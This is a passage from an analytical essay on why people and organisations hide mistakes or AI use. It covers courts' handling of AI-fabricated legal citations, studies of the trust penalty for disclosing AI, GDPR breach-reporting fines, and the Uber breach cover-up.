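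The Ninth Circuit had good reason to want the explanation. One of the invented cases, "Eduardo v. Garland", appeared in both appeals, and if the cause was an unread AI draft rather than a typing mistake, everything else the firm has filed is in doubt. But a lawyer who would have filed a plain correction must now also admit to careless AI use and invite questions about her other briefs, so some will leave the error alone. A court that wants the full story would do well to promise something in return, which the Ninth Circuit did not do when it wrote "may have been warranted".

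### Disclosing the AI or checking the citations

Courts have also tried to get the truth earlier, when a lawyer files the brief. The Fifth Circuit, the court in *Fletcher*, considered a rule that would have made lawyers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked what it wrote. After thirteen people sent comments, the court dropped the rule and put a reminder on its website instead.

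The Ninth Circuit's general rules also let lawyers prepare a brief however they like. By signing it, they promise that they have reviewed it and are responsible for its accuracy. In *LNU*, though, the judges ordered that for two years every filing by one firm's lawyers must state under penalty of perjury whether they used generative AI and which tool, and certify that the signer has reviewed the filing and that its citations and quotations refer to existing authority. The Oregon court set a stricter condition for the lawyer in *Ringo* if he stayed on the case. He had to certify that he had written the new brief without an AI draft, had read every source, and had confirmed that each one existed.

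Newer proposals focus on checking what lawyers cite. Demir describes a Texas proposal under which anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The State Bar of California has proposed amending its rule on candour to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. As Demir summarises them, both proposals apply whether or not the lawyer used AI.

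That is probably the right emphasis, since a duty to disclose AI use would have missed the problem in several of these cases. The *Doiban* lawyer said that his office had used AI only for an outline, and that his staff had copied the fake citations from a web page that looked legitimate. The lawyer in *Dec* blamed another brief. The *LNU* lawyers said they had not suspected AI because their firm prohibited it. If those accounts are true, all of these lawyers could have certified in good faith that AI had played no part in their legal research, but none could honestly have certified that they had checked every citation.

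Requiring lawyers to disclose AI use could help a clerk who is short of time check the riskier briefs first. This becomes less useful as more lawyers use AI and as software makes it easy to check every brief. Disclosure rules can also penalise a lawyer whose citations are all correct.

A duty to certify that someone checked the citations can also discourage lawyers from admitting mistakes. Lawyers who sign without checking already break Rule 11, so the certificate mostly serves as a reminder and makes the lie more explicit. That may help, as compulsory statements did in the Queensland experiment. But a lawyer who certifies her citations and later finds a fake one has to confess a false certificate as well as a false citation, which gives her another reason to say nothing unless the court lets her correct both.

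The Ninth Circuit treats the use of AI as irrelevant to whether a lawyer broke the rules on accurate filing, but relevant to whether she was honest about the mistake once someone found it. This distinction makes sense for most lawyers. The sworn statement about AI tools suits the firm in *LNU* because its lawyers had repeatedly given the court false explanations, and another false one under oath would risk a perjury charge.

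## Why do people hide AI use that is allowed?

Many people hide their AI use even when no rule forbids it, because they worry about what a client, manager or reader will think. A court or journal that requires disclosure adds an official penalty for hiding it, but disclosing it still harms a person's reputation.

People who hide allowed AI use rarely need to delete logs or invent a story. They only have to say nothing, so hiding has almost none of the drawbacks that made lawyers hesitate in the earlier example.

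### The loss of trust

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less for disclosing it. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed it, did not prevent the loss of trust. Even frequent AI users trusted people less for disclosing AI use.

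*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) reports that trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use. Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront may still be the better policy, but that is good advice only for someone with a fair chance of getting caught.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) is a follow-up that looked at why trust falls. It asked 94 people to imagine working for a warehouse company and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a spinning loading symbol. The average trust score was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of 15%. The first group also thought his way of working was less typical and that he was less committed and less authentic. A dismissal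 letter is probably one of the worst things to write with ChatGPT, so the drop may be smaller for other tasks. The sample was small, but a second experiment with the same design produced the same pattern.

Some people will pay to punish AI users. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, paid people in the UK to count emojis in five picture grids, with a bonus of up to £1. Some could press a button to see a correct answer from an AI model, so using AI was clearly allowed. Another 491 people then received 40p each and could spend it on destroying the counters' bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed 5p, and the spender gained nothing. On average, they spent about 7p to destroy 36% of the bonus of counters who had used AI on all five grids. Part of that may be spite, since people in similar games sometimes destroy money for no reason, but they destroyed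 more of a counter's bonus the more that counter had used AI.

The same experiment tested whether honesty helps. Some counters reported their own AI use, and the people with the 40p saw only the report. Heavy users who reported their own use lost less than those whose use was on record. But counters who reported using no AI lost more than those whose records showed none, presumably because the people with the 40p suspected them of lying.

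### Where AI use is normal

The penalty for disclosing AI use may depend on how common AI is. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft software engineers each review the same four pieces of code in October and November 2025. Each piece carried randomly assigned labels stating whether its author had used AI and whether the author was junior or senior. The AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or of the author's competence, but engineers rated identical code lower when it was labeled as a junior author's work.

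Nearly all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves, and they rated their comfort with disclosing it at 6.17 out of 7 on average. Butler and colleagues contrast this with a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where only 41% of engineers had adopted AI. Reviewers there rated engineers who used AI 9% less competent, and nearly all of that difference came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.

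This partly conflicts with Schilke and Reimann, who found a loss of trust among frequent AI users too. One possible reason is that an engineer can judge the code by reading it, while an investor or client often has to rely on the person. Butler and colleagues also measured competence and code quality rather than trust, and some of their reviewers may have missed the label, since only 28 of 238 sets of feedback on AI-labelled code mentioned AI.

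Results from other kinds of work also differ. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped with it. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that the effect in advertising was positive in some cases and negative in others.

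### What workers admit to

The best survey evidence on hidden AI use at work comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025). They surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers, between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025).

Among employees who used AI, 57% said they had done so in ways that were not transparent. The figure combines answers about how often they had avoided revealing their AI use and how often they had presented AI-generated content as their own. It appears to include people who answered "rarely", while about four in ten answered "sometimes" or more often to each question. Neither question covered whether a rule required disclosure or whether anybody wanted to know, so a person who let ChatGPT tidy up an email and didn't mention it could be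 counted as hiding AI use.

Unclear rules are a likelier cause of hidden AI use than bans, which can't explain most of it because only about 6% of employees said their employer banned generative AI. About 41% said there was no policy, 19% didn't know whether there was one, and 56% of AI users had used it at work without knowing whether it was allowed.

KPMG reports more rule-breaking, such as uploading company information to a public AI tool, where employers ban generative AI. The share of employees who broke rules was 67% where the employer banned it, 56% where it had a policy on its use, and 33% where it had neither. Part of the gap exists because employees can't break a policy their employer doesn't have. Some employers may also have banned AI because their staff were already misusing it. The figures cover rule-breaking, so they don't show whether a ban makes people hide their AI use more.

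People still give the same reasons for silence, although these answers are almost two years old and AI has since become more ordinary at work. One person quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Others would tell colleagues but not clients. Some readily disclosed their use because they did not want credit for work that AI had done. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, cites research that people conceal AI use more when the stakes are high or when others will judge them personally by the result, and both are true of a court filing.

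### Scientific papers

In scientific publishing, researchers can compare declared AI use with estimates from the text. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, examined 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and nearly all of these allowed AI but required authors to disclose it. AI-style text spread just as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one.

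He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, about 0.1%, disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. The share rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. Even then, there was only one disclosure for roughly every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use.

About two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy. About 70% of the journals had one, so we would expect roughly that share by chance if the sampled papers were split in the same way. The requirement seems to have had very little effect on disclosure.

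The ratio of 40 to 1 overstates deliberate hiding, though. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but some journals collect them in a cover letter or submission form. Their detection method can't distinguish a paper that AI polished from one that it largely wrote, and some policies were probably too new to have had much effect. Many authors may also think they have nothing to declare. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) cites a survey of 5,229 academics in which more than 90% accepted AI for editing and translation under at least some conditions.

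Fear is still a reasonable explanation for why some people hide AI use that is allowed. Mirończuk describes an experiment in which 402 Americans judged a researcher who delegated part of a project either to a language model or to a PhD student. They trusted the researcher less, and expected less accurate work, when the help came from the model. They weren't told how the researcher checked the output.

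Other authors may not disclose AI use because it seems normal to them or because they have decided for themselves that it was appropriate. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a survey of 777 researchers that suggests both reasons. If these reasons are right, disclosure could become less embarrassing without becoming much more common.

### Coursework and false accusations

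King's Business School in London required students to declare AI use in their coursework, but in 2024 Chahna Gonsalves reported that up to 74% had not declared theirs. Students cited fear of academic penalties, unclear guidance and uneven enforcement.

AI use among students has since become close to universal, at 92% according to University of Economics – Varna (2025), a Bulgarian university commenting on a later study. It argues that universities can't demand disclosure if they respond only with punishment, and it wants safe harbours where students can discuss how they worked. This is an opinion that still needs to be tested.

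Universities and journals could instead enforce their rules with AI detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Detectors make many mistakes. In research from 2023, their accuracy was often below 80%. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 essays contain undeclared AI text and that a detector classifies 80% of each kind of essay correctly. It will flag 160 of the 200 and 160 of the other 800, so half of the accused students will have done nothing wrong. Newer detectors may be better, but AI text keeps getting harder to recognise.

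Detectors' mistakes affect some writers more than others. Mirończuk notes that detectors may wrongly flag the prose of people who write in English as a second language. A study by He and Bu found that AI-style text grew fastest in countries where English is not the main language, probably because authors there gain most from help with their English. The authors with the most reason to use AI openly therefore also have the most to fear from a detector. Mirończuk also cites a warning about a "style tax", in which researchers flatten their prose so that it won't look machine-made.

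An honest declaration offers little protection if readers disbelieve it, as they did in the emoji experiment. If a student declares that she used no AI and a detector then flags her work, she appears to have lied as well as cheated. If she admits to a little harmless AI editing, the marker may assume she used it for more. Drafts that show how she worked would help her more than either statement.

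### When requiring a label pays

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models the same choice for people who make content, such as videos, for an online platform. Each creator can work without AI, use AI and label it, or use AI and hide it. Labelled AI content loses some of its audience. A creator who hides AI use keeps the full audience if the platform's detector misses it. If the detector catches it, the creator loses the audience that labelling would have lost, suffers a further loss of trust, and is penalized.

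Suppose a video earns $100 and the platform keeps 30%, so the creator receives $70. The video costs $50 to make without AI and $25 with it, and the quality is the same. The detector catches hidden AI 60% of the time, and getting caught costs the creator a further 20% of whatever audience a label would have left. These figures mostly follow the ones Wu and colleagues use in their charts. If s is the share of the audience that stays after a label, and P the penalty, the creator's profit is

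- without AI: 70 − 50 = $20
- with AI, labelled: 70s − 25
- with AI, hidden: 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × (56s − P) − 25

| Audience kept after a label | Without AI | AI, labelled | AI, hidden, no penalty | AI, hidden, $8 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $20.00 | $3.00 | $16.44 | $11.64 |
| 55% | $20.00 | $13.50 | $21.48 | $16.68 |
| 70% | $20.00 | $24.00 | $26.52 | $21.72 |
| 90% | $20.00 | $38.00 | $33.24 | $28.44 |

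With no penalty, the creator who would keep 55% of their audience and the one who would keep 70% both hide their AI use. The $8 penalty makes the 70% creator label the video, but the 55% creator gives up AI. If creators' audiences vary evenly between total rejection and total acceptance, as the model assumes, about 26% of creators hide their AI use when there is no penalty. The $8 penalty stops all of them from hiding it, but slightly more than half give up AI.

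So small a penalty works only because the detector catches most hidden AI. If it caught 20%, the penalty would have to be about $91, more than the creator earns from the video. (Wu and colleagues consider only detectors that are right more than half the time.)

They find that requiring labels raises the platform's profit only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both intermediate. When AI content is poor, the rule mostly discourages creators from using AI and adds little to the platform's income. When AI content is very good, labels drive viewers away from videos they would have enjoyed, so the platform earns more without the rule. When the rule raises profit, it discourages AI use mainly among creators whose viewers dislike AI most. If a platform keeps the rule anyway as AI improves, its best penalty for hiding AI use eventually falls to zero.

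"Pays" here means pays the platform. In the model, creators as a group always earn less under compulsory labels. Wu and colleagues also assume that falsely accused creators can clear their names at no cost, though a detector that is right 60% of the time wrongly flags 40% of the videos made without AI. They don't account for viewers getting used to AI, which the Microsoft study suggests might happen.

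### When no fine is low enough

Suppose a consultant would lose $1,000 in work if she disclosed her AI use and $3,000 if somebody else exposed it. Without any official penalty, disclosure is cheaper on average only if her chance of exposure is above one in three. If the chance is 10%, staying silent costs her $300 on average.

A lower fine for disclosing can't change her mind, because disclosing would cost her $1,000 even with no fine. Her professional body would have to fine her more than $7,000 for silence, so that a 10% chance of losing more than $10,000 in total outweighed the $1,000. That is a very large penalty for not mentioning something she was allowed to do. If the body relied on a detector to enforce it, it would also fine some people who had used no AI.

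It would be easier to reduce what people lose by disclosing. If disclosure cost her only $250 in lost work, she would disclose at the same 10% risk without any fine. Employers can reduce the loss by using AI openly themselves, as Microsoft's engineers do. An authority that needs the information for its own checks can also keep it private. An author can tell a journal editor about AI use in a cover letter that readers don't see, and a judge could accept the same kind of statement from a lawyer without putting it on the public docket.

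## What do data protection fines show about reporting breaches?

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that loses control of personal data to tell a regulator about most breaches, but to tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high. This is similar to letting an author tell an editor about AI use in private, which avoids most of the embarrassment of telling readers. The GDPR also allows very large fines. It has applied since May 2018, so there are now more than eight years of evidence on how a duty to report works alongside a fear of punishment.

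Article 33 of the GDPR requires an organisation to notify its national regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible. The notice must describe what happened, roughly how many people it affects, the likely consequences and the organisation's response. A breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk needs no notice, but the organisation must still record it.

The GDPR has two ceilings for fines, which JD Supra summarises as the higher of €10 million or 2% of annual turnover, and the higher of €20 million or 4%. The turnover is worldwide, so a company with sales of €5 billion could pay up to €100 million under the lower ceiling and €200 million under the upper one. (The EU later used the same design, with different percentages, for fines under its AI Act.)

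Failing to report a breach comes under the lower ceiling. Poor security does too, but a regulator can also treat it as a violation of the GDPR's basic principles, which comes under the upper ceiling. The maximum fine for hiding a breach can therefore be half the maximum for the security failure that caused it. If the regulator decides that the two violations are linked, the total fine cannot exceed the ceiling for the more serious one. A company already facing the maximum for poor security may then have little more to lose by keeping quiet, as in Stigler's point about the thief.

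### What a notice earns

When regulators set a fine, Article 83 requires them to consider, among other things, how serious the violation was, whether it was deliberate, what the organisation did to limit the damage, and how the regulator found out, particularly whether the organisation reported it. This last factor suggests that organisations that report will be fined less.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explains how to apply these factors in its *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023). The regulator first decides which conduct it is punishing. It then picks a starting amount, which is at most 10% of the legal ceiling for a violation of low seriousness and 20% to 100% for one of high seriousness. It can cut this amount heavily for a small company. In one of the Board's examples, a dating app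 with sales of €500,000 has sold its users' sensitive data, and the starting range of €4 million to €20 million is cut to 0.25% of that, or €10,000 to €50,000. Next, the regulator raises or lowers the fine for aggravating and mitigating circumstances. Finally, it checks the result against the ceiling and considers whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

The discount for reporting mostly disappears at the third stage. The EDPB tells regulators to treat a notice that Article 33 requires as neutral, because the organisation had to send it anyway, and to treat ordinary cooperation and a clean record the same way. An organisation may get a reduction if it acts quickly to limit the harm, or if it reports a violation before the regulator knows about it and without any duty to do so.

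The EDPB's reasoning is understandable, since few people expect a reward for obeying the law. But it means the incentive to report has to come from the penalty for not reporting and from any chance a company that reports has of avoiding a fine altogether.

Suppose a company's poor security would earn it a €1 million fine. The company thinks that reporting a breach would bring a 5% chance of that fine and a certain loss of €400,000 in customers and compensation, so reporting costs €450,000 on average. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the breach comes out anyway. It would then pay the full fine, lose the same €400,000, and pay an extra penalty, G, for not reporting. Silence costs 0.2 × (€1,400,000 + G) on average, so reporting is cheaper only if G is more than €850,000.

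Compensation could become a larger part of that sum. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) describes a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that people can claim compensation for fear or annoyance after a violation if they can prove they felt it. An English appeal court has ruled that claimants no longer have to show their distress was serious. But Ireland's Supreme Court expects awards for distress alone to be "very, very modest".

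A company can't look up G in advance. The EDPB says that the adjustments can't be set by a table or percentage, and that its guidance need not let a company calculate its fine precisely. However, the EDPB does allow regulators to set fixed fines for some types of violation, and recommends announcing them beforehand. Publishing fixed fines for late breach notices would be a sensible use of that power.

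### Is hiding punished more than the breach?

The amounts in four well-known decisions suggest that regulators fine late reporting less heavily than poor security. Regulators fined Twitter and Booking.com for reporting late, and British Airways and Marriott for poor security.

| Company | Violation punished | Timing of the notice | People or records affected | Fine | Fine per person or record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
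| Twitter, 2020 | Late notice, poor records | About 2 days late | 88,726 people | €450,000 | About €5 |
| Booking.com, 2020 | Late notice | 22 days late | 4,109 people | €475,000 | About €116 |
| British Airways, 2020 | Poor security | The day after it learned | About 430,000 people | £20 million | About £47 |
| Marriott, 2020 | Poor security | No finding of lateness | 339 million records | £18.4 million | About 5p |

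A software bug at Twitter made some users' private posts public. Its US lawyers recognised on 3 January 2019 that this might be a reportable breach, but the data protection officer of its Irish company did not hear until 7 January, and the company reported it the next day. Ireland's regulator first proposed a fine below €300,000. Other national regulators objected that it was too low, and the EDPB told the Irish regulator to raise it. At Booking.com, criminals tricked hotel staff in the United Arab Emirates into giving up their logins. The company learned of this on 13 January 2019 and told the Dutch regulator on 7 February.

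In 2019 the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had announced much larger fines of £183 million for British Airways and £99 million for Marriott. It later dropped a draft method based on turnover and started again from £30 million and £28 million. It took 20% off each for how the companies responded to the attacks, including how they dealt with customers, and another £4 million off each because of the pandemic. That 20% is much less than the 75% discount the lawyer in the earlier example would need before reporting became her cheapest option.

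These totals are hard to compare because of selection. British Airways and Marriott had enormous breaches, while Booking.com had a tiny one and paid a larger fine per person affected than either. Regulators also fine only a small share of the companies that report breaches, presumably those with the worst security, so the typical company that reports on time pays no fine. The record includes companies that eventually reported, such as Twitter and Booking.com, but includes those that never reported only if somebody exposed them.

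Ireland's December 2024 fine against Meta avoids some of these difficulties, because one regulator punished both kinds of violation in a single breach. Attackers had accessed about 29 million Facebook accounts in 2018. The regulator fined Meta €240 million for designing its systems badly, €8 million for leaving information out of its breach notice, and €3 million for failing to document the breach properly. The reporting failures made up about 4% of the total. Meta did report the breach, though, so even this case doesn't show how large the fine for hiding one would be.

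Admitting fault later can reduce a fine much more than reporting a breach promptly. DLA Piper lists a £14 million fine on Capita, a British outsourcing company, for a 2023 breach in which hackers stole millions of people's information. The ICO had proposed £45 million but settled for less than a third of that after Capita admitted liability and agreed not to appeal. The reduction also reflected improvements the company had made. A company that expects such a deal has less to fear from delaying its report, just as a generous discount for apologising in court can discourage a lawyer from reporting her own mistake.

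### The breach that Uber bought

Uber, the ride-hailing company, hid a breach that later became public. It had reported an earlier breach late. In May 2014 a hacker found a login key that Uber had left in code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. The hacker used the key to download sensitive information about tens of thousands of drivers from Uber's data storage at Amazon. Uber noticed in September 2014 but didn't tell the drivers until February 2015. In January 2016 it settled with New York's attorney general over the delay for $20,000.

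The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, also began investigating Uber's security. The rest of this account comes from Judge Margaret McKeown's 2025 opinion for the Ninth Circuit, which Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). Uber had hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, in 2015. He gave a presentation to the FTC's staff, testified about how Uber encrypted its data, and supervised at least two of Uber's official statements.

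In October 2016 hackers broke into Uber's private GitHub account, found the same sort of key, and downloaded the unencrypted names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. They also took the personal details of 57 million customers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. Sullivan, who was at Uber at the time, had just testified on the subject, and he and his team knew that the news would "play very badly" with the FTC.

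Nobody told the FTC about the theft. Sullivan's group traced the hackers and paid them $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. In return, the hackers promised to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research. At the appeal hearing, according to Courthouse News, a prosecutor said that the programme's rules excluded anyone who used an Amazon key to download data, and that Sullivan had raised its maximum payment from $10,000 to $100,000. Sullivan also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's data was encrypted.

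In the autumn of 2017, Sullivan told Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, about the hack. He falsely said the hackers had downloaded no data, and left out how much Uber had paid. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

Uber paid $100,000 to keep a data breach secret, and the resulting settlements and fines came to about $150 million. In September 2018 it agreed to pay $148 million to the 50 US states and the District of Columbia, mainly for failing to report the breach. European regulators, applying laws from before the GDPR, fined it £385,000 in Britain, €600,000 in the Netherlands and €400,000 in France. The FTC imposed no fine but revised its settlement with Uber to add further reporting duties.

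Even so, hiding the breach could have seemed financially worthwhile in 2016. If prompt reporting would have cost Uber $20 million in fines and lost business, which is only a guess, silence was cheaper on average as long as the chance of discovery was below about 13%. Uber's only previous penalty for late reporting was $20,000.

In 2022 prosecutors agreed not to charge Uber, citing the new managers' decision to investigate and disclose the breach. They did try Sullivan, and a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of knowing about a felony and concealing it. The government asked for prison, but in May 2023 the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and warned that the next person in his position should expect to be locked up.

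Sullivan appealed. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026) argue that the prosecution treated a security officer's ordinary work as a crime. Thirty-one other employees knew of the incident, including Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, and two in-house lawyers, one of whom was managing the FTC case. The trial judge had described the payment as part of the solution, not a cover-up. On the narrower legal point, the lawyers wanted the jury to decide whether there was a "nexus", meaning that Sullivan's conduct would naturally and probably obstruct the investigation and that he knew it.

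The Ninth Circuit rejected this because the jury already had to find that he knew of the investigation and intentionally tried to obstruct it. McKeown added that a rational jury could have found a nexus anyway. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case (*Order List*, 2026), so his conviction stands.

The conviction makes a cover-up riskier for the person who runs it, as a concealment premium should. But it may also lead a security officer who is unsure whether an incident counts as a breach to put less in writing.

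### How many breaches go unreported?

Uber's breach came out because a new boss asked questions. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018) used share prices to study whether other companies hide attacks. They compared attacks that US companies had disclosed with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack and by about 3.6% when a withheld one was discovered. The researchers concluded that managers withhold the more serious attacks, and estimated that managers disclose when investors already put the chance of an attack at about 40%. Some of the larger fall may be investors punishing the secrecy itself, and the data leave out attacks that nobody discovered.

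The official counts are much larger, but they have the same weakness as the count of false citations. The law firm DLA Piper has surveyed European regulators every year since the GDPR took effect. The table combines its latest survey with the earlier ones.

| Year to late January | Fines | Breach notices per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €159 million | 331 |
| 2022 | About €1.1 billion | 356 |
| 2023 | €1.64 billion | 300 |
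| 2024 | €1.78 billion | 335 |
| 2025 | About €1.2 billion | 363 |
| 2026 | About €1.2 billion | 443 |

Fines rose more than tenfold between 2021 and 2024, while the number of breach notices hardly changed. Notices then rose by 22% in a year when fines were flat. DLA Piper isn't sure why notices rose, but suggests that more cyber-attacks, more news coverage and new EU laws with their own reporting duties may have contributed. So the totals don't support the idea that big fines discourage companies from reporting breaches, or the idea that they make companies report more.

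Most of the money from data protection fines has nothing to do with breaches. Fines in 2025 totaled €1.146 billion, according to figures from the EDPB's annual report cited by PPC Land (2026). Ireland imposed €530.8 million of this, nearly all of it in a single fine on TikTok for sending data to China. France imposed €486 million, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*, so the two countries accounted for almost 90% of the total. GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025* puts the number of fines at 2,161. The average fine outside Ireland and France was about €62,000.

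These figures also give a rough upper limit on a company's risk of being fined after reporting a breach. Regulators in the same countries received about 150,000 breach notices in a year. Even if every fine had followed a notice, which is far from true, only about one notice in 70 would have led to a fine.

The differences between countries are the best sign that many breaches go unreported. Last year Dutch organisations reported 224 breaches per 100,000 people, Danish ones 167, French ones 14 and Italian ones 4. The Netherlands is very unlikely to have about 55 times as many breaches per person as Italy. Part of the gap may come from Dutch organisations reporting trivial mistakes, but Italian organisations are very probably not reporting some important ones.

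Fear of fines does not explain the pattern well. Denmark's regulator can only recommend a fine to a court, and Denmark has the third-highest rate of breach notices. The British regulator also imposes few fines, yet Britain's rate is only 15. Habit and local guidance probably matter more. The Dutch, for example, had their own reporting law from 2016.

Future counts of reported breaches will be even harder to interpret if the EU adopts a proposal from November 2025. It would require organizations to report only breaches likely to pose a high risk, give them 96 hours instead of 72, and create a single website for reports. Reports would fall sharply even if organizations hid no more breaches than before. Overloaded regulators would have more time for serious cases, but they would no longer hear about the small failures that sometimes come before large ones.

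There is less research on how fines change companies. Ford and colleagues (2023) studied 25 announcements of GDPR fines against listed companies and found that share prices fell by about 1% over the next three days, which usually cost shareholders far more than the fine. That gives managers a reason to avoid fines, but they could do so by improving security or by not reporting breaches, and share prices don't show which they chose.

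### A notice that cannot be used as evidence

Germany has tried to remove one reason organisations don't report breaches, which is that the report could be used against them. Under Section 43 of its Federal Data Protection Act, a breach notice may be used in fine proceedings against the organisation that sent it only if that organisation consents. Section 42 does the same for criminal cases. The protection covers notices to the regulator and to the people affected. It follows from the principle that nobody should have to supply evidence against themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a law that requires people to report their own failures.

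Under this rule, known as use immunity, a company that reports a hack can still be fined for poor security, but the regulator has to prove the case without using the report as evidence. If it could do so in 30% of cases, the rule would cut the average fine for a reported breach by 70% without a published discount. A company that hides the breach gets no protection and can also be fined for failing to report.

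The rule has not stopped German regulators from fining companies. In 2018 hackers stole user data from Knuddels, a chat site, which reported the breach. While cooperating with the regulator in Baden-Württemberg, Knuddels revealed that it had stored passwords as plain text. The regulator fined it €20,000, a low sum that reflected its openness. In 2025, according to DLA Piper, the federal regulator fined a telecommunications company €30 million for weak security and another €15 million for poor control of its contractors. That investigation began with outside information, not a breach notice.

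Knuddels also shows the limits of the protection. It covers the notice, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers what the regulator learns by following up. A cautious company might therefore send a bare notice and then say as little as possible, when the regulator most needs to know what went wrong. Some lawyers doubt that a national law may limit fines under the GDPR in this way. The rule also doesn't stop customers from leaving or victims from suing.

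The rule has not visibly made German organisations readier to report breaches. Germany had 41 notices per 100,000 people last year, tenth of the 31 countries in DLA Piper's ranking. The Netherlands, Denmark, Finland and Ireland were all far ahead without such a rule. But part of the German figure is an extrapolation, and nobody knows what the rate would be if companies had no protection. Germany had a similar rule before the GDPR, so comparing reporting before and after the GDPR wouldn't isolate the rule's effect. A clear test would need a country that adopted or repealed such a rule without other changes at the same time.

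### Reprimands instead of fines

In June 2022 Britain's ICO began a two-year trial of a different approach for public bodies such as hospitals, councils, police forces and government departments. It would mostly issue published reprimands, and would fine these bodies only in the worst cases and at a reduced rate. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, argued that a fine on a hospital comes out of the budget for patients, who may also be the victims of the breach.

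The ICO's reductions in fines were large. It fined the Ministry of Defence £350,000 over an email that exposed Afghans seeking relocation, when the fine might have been £1 million. After the trial period, it fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 instead of £5.6 million for mistakenly publishing details of its entire workforce.

The ICO reviewed the trial in December 2024 and kept the approach. Public bodies had said that published reprimands were an effective deterrent, mainly because they damaged the bodies' reputations, and that they got senior managers' attention. But many organisations outside central government knew little about the trial, and the ICO accepted that it had not been clear enough about which organisations the trial covered or what would still lead to a fine.

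Those answers came from the people who benefit from lower fines, so they are weak evidence of deterrence. They also don't show whether public bodies reported more of their mistakes. A published reprimand may not encourage much reporting if a public body fears damage to its reputation most. British breach notices from all sectors rose by about 7% last year, well below the European average. In November 2025 more than 70 civil liberties groups, academics and privacy campaigners asked a parliamentary committee to investigate what they called a "collapse in enforcement activity" at the ICO.

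Leniency towards public bodies makes some sense if their managers gain little from cutting corners, but the trial lowered the penalty whether bodies came forward or were caught, with no discount for reporting. Under the earlier model, that reduces both the temptation to hide a breach and the incentive to prevent one.

### Reports that nobody writes

An organisation can report a breach on time and still hide how it happened. After a serious attack, it normally hires forensic investigators to find out how the attackers got in. Their report would be useful to regulators and to other companies with the same weakness, but also to customers' lawyers.

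In the United States, legal privilege can keep documents secret if a lawyer commissioned them to prepare for a lawsuit. Woods, Böhme, Wolff and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Lost*, interviewed 69 experts and found that cyber insurers commonly appoint lawyers to direct breach investigations. The lawyers often advise investigators not to write down how to fix the problem, or not to write a formal report. They also restrict who can see any documents the investigators do write. Involving lawyers adds contracts and messages, which can slow the response to an ongoing attack.

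Court decisions have given companies reason to share less about breaches. In 2020 a judge ordered Capital One, an American bank, to give the forensic report on a breach to customers who were suing it, partly because the bank would have needed the report for its business anyway. The bank had also given copies to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

A company that has notified the regulator of a breach can still legally conceal what happened by having its lawyers run the investigation and avoid making a written record. Heavier fines for late notice don't prevent this, because the company has already sent its notice. They may encourage it, because a written admission could then lead to a larger fine. Other organisations can't learn from an attack that nobody has described, and the company's own engineers may never see the findings. An AI developer could ask its lawyers to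 run an incident investigation in the same way.

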